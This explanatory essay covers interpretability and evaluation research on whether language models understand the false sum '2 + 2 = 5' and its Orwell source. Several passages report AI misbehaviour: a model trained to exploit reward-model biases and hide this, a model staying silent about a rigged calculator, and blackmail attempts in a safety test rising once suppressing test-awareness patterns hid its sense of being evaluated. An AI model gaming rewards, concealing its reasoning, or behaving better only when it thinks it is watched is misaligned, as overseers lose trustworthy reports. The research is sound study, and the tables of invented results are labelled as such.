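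The case closest to recovering a source involved a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic's researchers had trained on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study. According to the documents, the study listed 52 biases in the systems that score models' answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. When Fraser-Taliente's team translated the model's activations into text, the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

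That may not show where the habit came from, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model. It had learned from the same documents and could have supplied the name itself. The same doubt would apply to Orwell, since any verbaliser built from a large model has already learned about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Researchers can sometimes settle such doubts by checking the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect a fault in the training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples explained why the model was representing Russian, which the activations alone had not shown.

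The method also detected an unstated reaction to a wrong number. Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. References to an error appeared only at the reported answer. A model can therefore register that a number is wrong without saying so, just as it could recognise Orwell's equation without mentioning him.

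Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those with other methods, because of the false details. They planned to add the tool to the checks for unspoken evaluation awareness that Anthropic runs before releasing future models. The tool is also slow and takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

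### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which produces a ranked list of single tokens instead of sentences. A token ranks highly if the current activations make the model more likely to write it, immediately or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measured how a tiny change to the activations in one layer alters the activations in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

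$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. In any single text, a pattern might lead to a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts keeps the patterns that generally make the model more likely to use the word.

At any moment only about 25 of these word patterns are noticeably active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part the *J-space*. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, which holds that people can report information once the brain has broadcast it to many specialised systems.

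The study does test arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and later "seven", although no number appeared in the reply.

It is less clear that the J-space would matter for 2 + 2. Gurnee's team replaced one word's pattern with another's, such as "France" with "China" in a question about a capital city, to see whether the answer would change to match. This worked best for countries and poorly for small number words. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may be bad at finding their patterns.

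The researchers also did not test whether a model needs the J-space to recite a text or name its source. The closest experiment used passages in various languages. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used different information to continue the passage than to answer questions about it.

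To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The model had been using the count all along, but the count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

If quotations work the same way, a model could finish Orwell's sentence without the J-space but need it to name Orwell. That would explain how a network can recite a line without being able to attribute it. The researchers' broadest experiment only partly supports this. They repeatedly removed the ten most active word patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to write, and tested what it could still do.

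| Little or no loss | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with no options supplied |
| Finding an answer in a supplied text | Summarising a text |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Reasoning in two steps |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The trivia result complicates that, because naming the source of "2 + 2 = 5" is both recalling a simple fact and answering a trivia question. A model without its J-space might pick Orwell from a list of four authors but fail to name him unprompted. People, too, generally find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it.

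Removing the J-space also made some predictions in ordinary text worse. One depended on the historical setting of a quoted speech, and without the J-space the model wrote something plausible but generic. This is the only example in the study that resembles recognising where a quotation comes from, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache prompted comes closer to Jacoby's method. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. Claude needed the pattern to hold an answer back, as a model must do when someone has removed the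 trick from a famous riddle. The comparison with recollection is loose because Claude had the passage in front of it and did not have to remember an earlier event.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness. In one well-known safety test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

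The researchers then removed the patterns for about 30 such words. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of replies, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, though it still declined in most runs and gave ethical reasons.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests a more mundane explanation for part of this. Removing the patterns may stop the model from writing words like "test" while it reasons, which then changes the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

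The lens can also show only words that are single tokens, so a title as long as *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would appear in pieces at best. Nor can it show how the words relate to one another. A list containing "Orwell", "false" and "Soviet" might mean that the model had identified the novel, or that the novel and the Soviet slogan were both still possible sources.

### A partial replication, and a pun about eggs

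Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They found the same general pattern, including a weak effect on what the model reported and moderate success in getting it to keep a concept in its working memory. They did not reproduce the arithmetic result, which Nanda thinks may be due to their own mistakes or the weaker model. The claim that a model's working memory contains intermediate results therefore has more outside support than the specific claim about sums. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, regard the case for a full global workspace as inconclusive.

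The replication's result on ambiguous input is more relevant to "2 + 2 = 5". Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the lens showed tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" on puns, crossword clues, lines of verse and at least one quotation.

To test whether these patterns had any effect, Nanda's group pushed the model's activations away from them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the normal model explained the pun on "beat", while the altered model described the nutritional benefits of eggs. A model that corrects the sum in an essay on propaganda fails in the same way, because it responds to the literal meaning and misses how the writer is using the words.

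The result is preliminary. The group picked these sample replies by hand and used only two prompts of each type. Removing the patterns, as opposed to pushing against them, had little effect. If the finding holds up, a model may represent that a sentence needs interpreting before the model has settled on an interpretation.

### Asking about a planted thought

These methods don't use the model's reports about its own internal state. To test those reports, researchers can add a pattern to the activations and prompt the model to describe what it detects. Because they chose the pattern, they can check whether the description is correct.

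Gurnee and colleagues planted patterns for single words, such as "lightning", in Sonnet 4.5 while it read a message about possible planted thoughts. It named the right word in most trials. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best carried J-space contents between tokens cut its success rate from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not. So the reports depended on both the planted pattern and those particular heads.

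The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something, so the model only had to name it. When nothing had been planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant".

In a stricter, earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the model had to notice and identify the planted thought before writing anything that gave it away, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this in about 20% of trials at the best settings. An independent researcher then tried the same test on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and got no successes in 400 trials. Weak patterns had no visible effect on the model's answers, while strong ones made it name the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as long strings of the word "caps".

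The 400 trials covered only two concepts, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and wording. At the right strength, a model with a 20% success rate would fail 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). Llama therefore probably can't do what Opus did with these two concepts, unless the researcher missed the right strength or the compressed version of Llama behaved differently from the original. The researcher suspects that the difference comes from Anthropic's training methods, but that is much less certain.

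Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could sometimes detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it, much as someone might recognise a man on the bus without remembering where they know him from. But their experiments used planted patterns, which are very different from text met in training. Dehaene and Naccache suggest a more relevant experiment, which is to look in the J-space for a "feeling of knowing", a signal that separates what a model knows from what it doesn't. Gurnee's team have found a possibly related signal. When they told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, the concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and words beginning with "fail" appeared there in 93% of trials, compared with 17% before chat training. They caution that the instruction itself, rather than any awareness of failing, may have produced those words.

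## What test would separate the two abilities, and would passing it show understanding?

Looking inside a network can reveal a cultural reference that the model never mentions, but comparing arithmetic with recognition requires scoring both on the same string. The test below is an example with invented results.

### Building a paired test

The test needs false equations that are also cultural references. Besides "2 + 2 = 5", an evaluator could use "six times nine is forty-two", from Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* series, in which a computer calculates that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, or "9 + 10 = 21", from a short online video in which a boy gives that answer. Each equation needs a control, which is a similar false equation with no cultural history.

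| Famous string | Control | Question to expose shallow association |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 8 | Does O'Brien hold up four fingers in Room 101? |
| 6 × 9 = 42 | 7 × 8 = 44 | Does the computer that calculated 42 also come up with "six times nine"? |
| 9 + 10 = 21 | 8 + 9 = 19 | Does the person who asks the boy accept his answer? |

Each control is wrong by the same amount as the famous sum it is paired with, so the two should be about equally hard. The controls also reveal guessing, because a model that names Orwell as the source of "3 + 4 = 8" is reacting to a false sum rather than recognising a quotation.

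The answer to every question in the last column is no. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien holds up his fingers in Part Three, Chapter 2, in a room that Orwell later places near the top of the building. Winston doesn't reach Room 101, deep underground, until Chapter 5, where he faces a cage of rats. A model that loosely associates Room 101 with torture may still answer yes, because it is the novel's most famous room. In Adams's story, the hero, Arthur Dent, produces "six times nine" by drawing letter tiles from a bag. The evaluator should mix in questions whose answer is yes, such as whether Winston faces the rats in Room 101, so that a model can't pass by always answering no.

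For each string, the evaluator asks for the result of the calculation, the source, a detail of the scene and a reply that fits a particular context, such as checking a child's homework or editing an essay. Each request needs a new conversation, because asking for the source tells the model that there is one. The question about the result should specify ordinary base-10 arithmetic, because six times nine is written as "42" in base 13 (4 × 13 + 2 = 54).

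Separate scores matter because an average can hide a large difference. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend them for any ability with several parts. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found such a difference in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and want. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, they asked small open models what characters in short stories knew, what the characters would do next and how to judge their behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.5% overall, but it recognised what a character knew 99.4% of the time and predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so its predictions were less accurate than random guessing.

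When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model what the character knew, its prediction accuracy rose to 63.2%, so it had been failing to use something it could recognise. In the paired test, a tester could likewise tell the model that "2 + 2 = 5" comes from Orwell before asking it to edit the essay. If the model then leaves the equation alone, it probably missed the reference the first time, but if it still changes the 5 to a 4, it has trouble using what it knows.

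### Two hundred invented trials

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 prompts using strings like these, each asking for both the sum and the source. Some include misleading text to make errors in the sums more likely. The results below are invented.

| | Source right | Source wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum right** | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| **Sum wrong** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 125 | 75 | 200 |

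If the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, the model would get both right in about

$$200 \times \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{125}{200} = 112.5$$

trials. The same calculation gives 67.5 trials with only the sum right, 12.5 with only the source right and 7.5 with neither. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the results are from these predictions:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(120-112.5)^2}{112.5} + \frac{(60-67.5)^2}{67.5} + \frac{(5-12.5)^2}{12.5} + \frac{(15-7.5)^2}{7.5} \approx 13.3$$

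If the two abilities were unrelated, a value this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tests of 200 independent trials each, so the abilities are associated. The model named the source in two-thirds of the trials where it got the sum right, but in only a quarter of those where it got the sum wrong. Even so, it often succeeded at one task and failed at the other, getting the sum right but missing the source in 60 trials.

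### Why 60 split trials prove little

Those 60 trials may mean only that naming the source is harder. Both tasks may depend on a single ability that varies from trial to trial, and naming the source may require more of it than doing the sum. If so, with the same totals as before, the model would never name the source without also getting the sum right.

| | Both right | Sum only | Source only | Neither |
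|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 120 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Two unrelated abilities | 112.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| One ability, source harder | 125 | 55 | 0 | 20 |

The results are closer to what we would expect from a single ability, and lucky guesses or slips in five trials would explain the difference. A single ability could therefore produce nearly all of the 60 splits.

The association is also open to doubt, because it may come from mixing easy strings with hard ones. Suppose that 100 of the trials used "2 + 2 = 5" and the model got both answers right every time. The other 100 used a harder sum with an obscure source, and the model got both right in 20, only the sum in 60, only the source in 5 and neither in 15. Together these results give the table of 200 trials, but neither string shows any association by itself. The model made no errors on the easy one. On the harder one, it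 got 80 sums and 25 sources right, so unrelated abilities would predict 100 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 trials with both right, which is what happened.

Repeating a string also adds less information than it seems to. Trials on the same string tend to come out alike. For $n$ trials made up of $m$ repeats of each string, with a correlation of $\rho$ between repeats, the effective number of trials for estimating the model's average score is

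$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ten strings, 20 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 trials give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. The chi-squared calculation also assumes independent trials, so the true probability could be much higher than its "once in 4,000". Using many different strings and comparing results across strings, rather than across repeats, would fix this. If all 200 trials used "2 + 2 = 5", they would measure only how reliably the model handles that equation.

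### Damaging one ability at a time

A double dissociation is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty between the tasks. Suppose the evaluator switches off two parts of a network, one at a time, and gets these results, which are invented.

| | Sum right | Source right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 90% | 62.5% |
| First part off | 88% | 15% |
| Second part off | 35% | 60% |

The one-ability account can explain the first ablation, since mild damage should affect the harder task first. But it can't explain the second, because if the shared ability was too weak for the model to do most of the sums, the model should hardly ever have named a source.

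Comparing two ablations of one network is better than comparing two different models, which may also differ in their training data or in how briefly they answer. The evaluator would still need to switch off random parts of the same size for comparison, as Transluce did with the Bible-verse neurons, and check that the damaged network could still write numbers and titles. Removing the weights behind recitation from OLMo-2 7B left most of its arithmetic intact. That is something like one of the two ablations, but the test also needs one that damages arithmetic and leaves recognition intact.

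Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe researchers using ablation in both directions, though to separate two ways of doing one task. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a circle of 113 positions, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is a full turn of 113 plus 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it started getting new sums right by adding angles.

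The researchers switched off the angle method at various points in training to see how well the network did from memory, then switched off everything else to see how well the method did alone. The method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on new sums peaked only later, as training removed the memorised information. The researchers could not have seen this from scores on the original examples, because memorisation and the angle method both gave the right answers there.

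An ablation that leaves the score unchanged is harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that several combinations of mechanisms in a language model may each be enough for a task. If the evaluator switches off one combination and another takes over, the score stays the same even though the first had been producing the answers.

### Do the questions measure recognition?

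Even a clean double dissociation would be misleading if the questions measured something other than recognition. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that it requires scores on tests of the same ability to agree (*convergent validity*) and the pattern of agreement to distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). Models that can name the source of "2 + 2 = 5" should therefore tend to be good at identifying other quotations. If recognition scores tracked long-division scores just as closely, the test might be measuring little more than general capability.

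Many benchmark designers offer no such evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About half the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. The reviewers often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages that depend on judgement are rough. This affects the figure for contested definitions more than the figure for statistical tests, which are easier to identify.

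A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models gave for abstract puzzles. When the puzzles were images, models used correct but unintended rules an average of 27.0% of the time. In puzzles about three-dimensional arrangement, for instance, few of the rules mentioned the arrangement, and many relied on simpler features such as density. The essay task in the paired test has the same weakness, since a model that never corrects anything would leave Orwell's equation alone and pass. To rule this out, the evaluator could put "3 + 4 = 8" in a similar essay as an ordinary slip that the model should correct.

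*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without having the mechanism being tested for. If understanding depends on a particular kind of mechanism, no list of questions can meet that standard, for a reason the philosopher Ned Block gave in 1981.

### A machine with every reply stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea grew out of Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by seeing whether a judge could tell its typed replies from a person's.

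Block imagines a large team writing down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores all of it. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine could discuss Orwell, correct a child's homework and explain why Room 101 is the wrong room, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever reply.

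One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ possibilities for each, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

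The size of the lookup table matters to an evaluator, though. Ten strings, 50 settings and four questions make only 2,000 replies, which a model could memorise if the test were public. No model could store replies to every setting an evaluator might invent, so passing a test of new and varied prompts is strong evidence that the model isn't using a lookup table, but not logical proof of anything more.

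Another objection is that Block has simply changed the meaning of "intelligent" to include internal processes. Block replies with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. We stop crediting Jones with the skill once we learn this, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes some account of how a performance comes about. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his conclusion about the machine. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, not the nature of its internal processes.

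Block's argument rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up whole replies. It does not require a machine to work as people do. If Martians talked and wrote as well as humans but had very different minds, Block would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Even a language model that is not a lookup table may pass a test without the understanding a person would need to pass it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions will expose the misunderstanding.

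The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each example 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't, with $f^*$ as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ that no person with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

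A human exam is a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do.

To look for potemkins, the team asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The team then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that the line didn't rhyme.

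| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ because a model could get half of the first task right by guessing, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that task's error rate to make 1 mean no better than chance. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the task with the fewest wrong answers look like the one models do worst on.

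A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. But it mistakenly halves all three rates, when the researchers doubled only the first. Its other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. The study also has no human scores for comparison. The researchers answer that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes in their examples, but a few chosen examples can't show how often people would fail the whole test.

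They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct judgements of examples. This improved the models' later results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

The formal definition has a related problem, because it makes no allowance for slips. A poet can understand haiku and still miscount a syllable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording. Likewise, a single mistake or success does not show whether a model has a concept.

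Mancoridis's team found more telling evidence by having models judge their own work. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases (which the paper doubles to give a score of 0.64), and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. It is hard to explain GPT-4o's contradictions by supposing that it had a stable but unusual idea of the concept. But o3-mini's results show that language models don't have to be this inconsistent. All the models in the study are now out of date, so its numbers can't be applied to current ones.

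The argument against testing models with human exams has held up better. A pupil who can explain that "2 + 2 = 5" comes from Orwell's novel and stands for a falsehood people are forced to accept would almost certainly not correct it in a friend's essay. An evaluator can't assume the same of a model, so the paired test includes both an explanation task and an editing task.

### What counts as understanding

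If a model passed every part of the test with prompts it had never seen, researchers would still disagree about whether it understood the equation. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey from that year that asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means.

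Some people hold that understanding is just sensible behaviour across enough situations. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would deserve as much credit for knowing the language as a person, whatever its mechanism. We judge other people by what they do and say, without examining their brains. On this view, a model that passed a broad enough version of the paired test would understand "2 + 2 = 5".

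The usual objection is that models can exploit clues that people don't notice. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Defenders of the behavioural view can fairly reply that a better behavioural test exposed the problem.

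Other researchers want evidence from inside the network. Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three levels. At the first, a model connects different forms of the same thing, as it would if "2 + 2 = 5" and "two and two make five" activated one internal feature. At the second, it links features into facts, such as the equation's connection to Orwell's novel. At the third, it has a general procedure instead of a list of cases, as Nanda's network did once it could add by angles.

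Their case against treating language models as versions of Block's machine rests on experiments that alter a network's internal state. Researchers trained a small network on written moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. When they altered its internal record of which discs were where, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than a correct move, because a network that had only memorised sequences would have no such record to alter. But Othello has just 64 squares, and the network seemed to rely less on its record near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

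Sceptics doubt that "understanding" is the right word for what language models do, however well they do it. Mitchell and Krakauer cite some who compare language models to libraries, which hold human knowledge without understanding any of it, and others who argue that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to credit models only with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions.

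The argument from bodily experience is weak for the sum or the novel's name, which people also learn from words and symbols. It is stronger for the torture scene, since a reader who has felt pain has some idea of why Winston gives in. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas but lack the body and continuous learning that would support human-like understanding.

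Queloz and Beckmann reply to the sceptics that people who rely on models can't avoid the question of understanding. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model needs to know whether it reflects the causes of the disease or only how doctors write. Calling these "good" and "bad" pattern matching would only rename the distinction. Her need for it explains why a benchmark score alone may not satisfy her, but it doesn't prove that models ever understand anything.

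They also reject the assumption that understanding must sit in one mechanism that supports every ability people expect to go with it. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each reply, so the ability to explain something is weaker evidence of the ability to use it than it is in a person. Queloz and Beckmann propose to credit a model with understanding when sound mechanisms are active in the right situations and control what it writes. By that standard, a model that has worked out 4 and recognised Orwell but still "corrects" the student's essay has two sound mechanisms, but the wrong one controls its reply.
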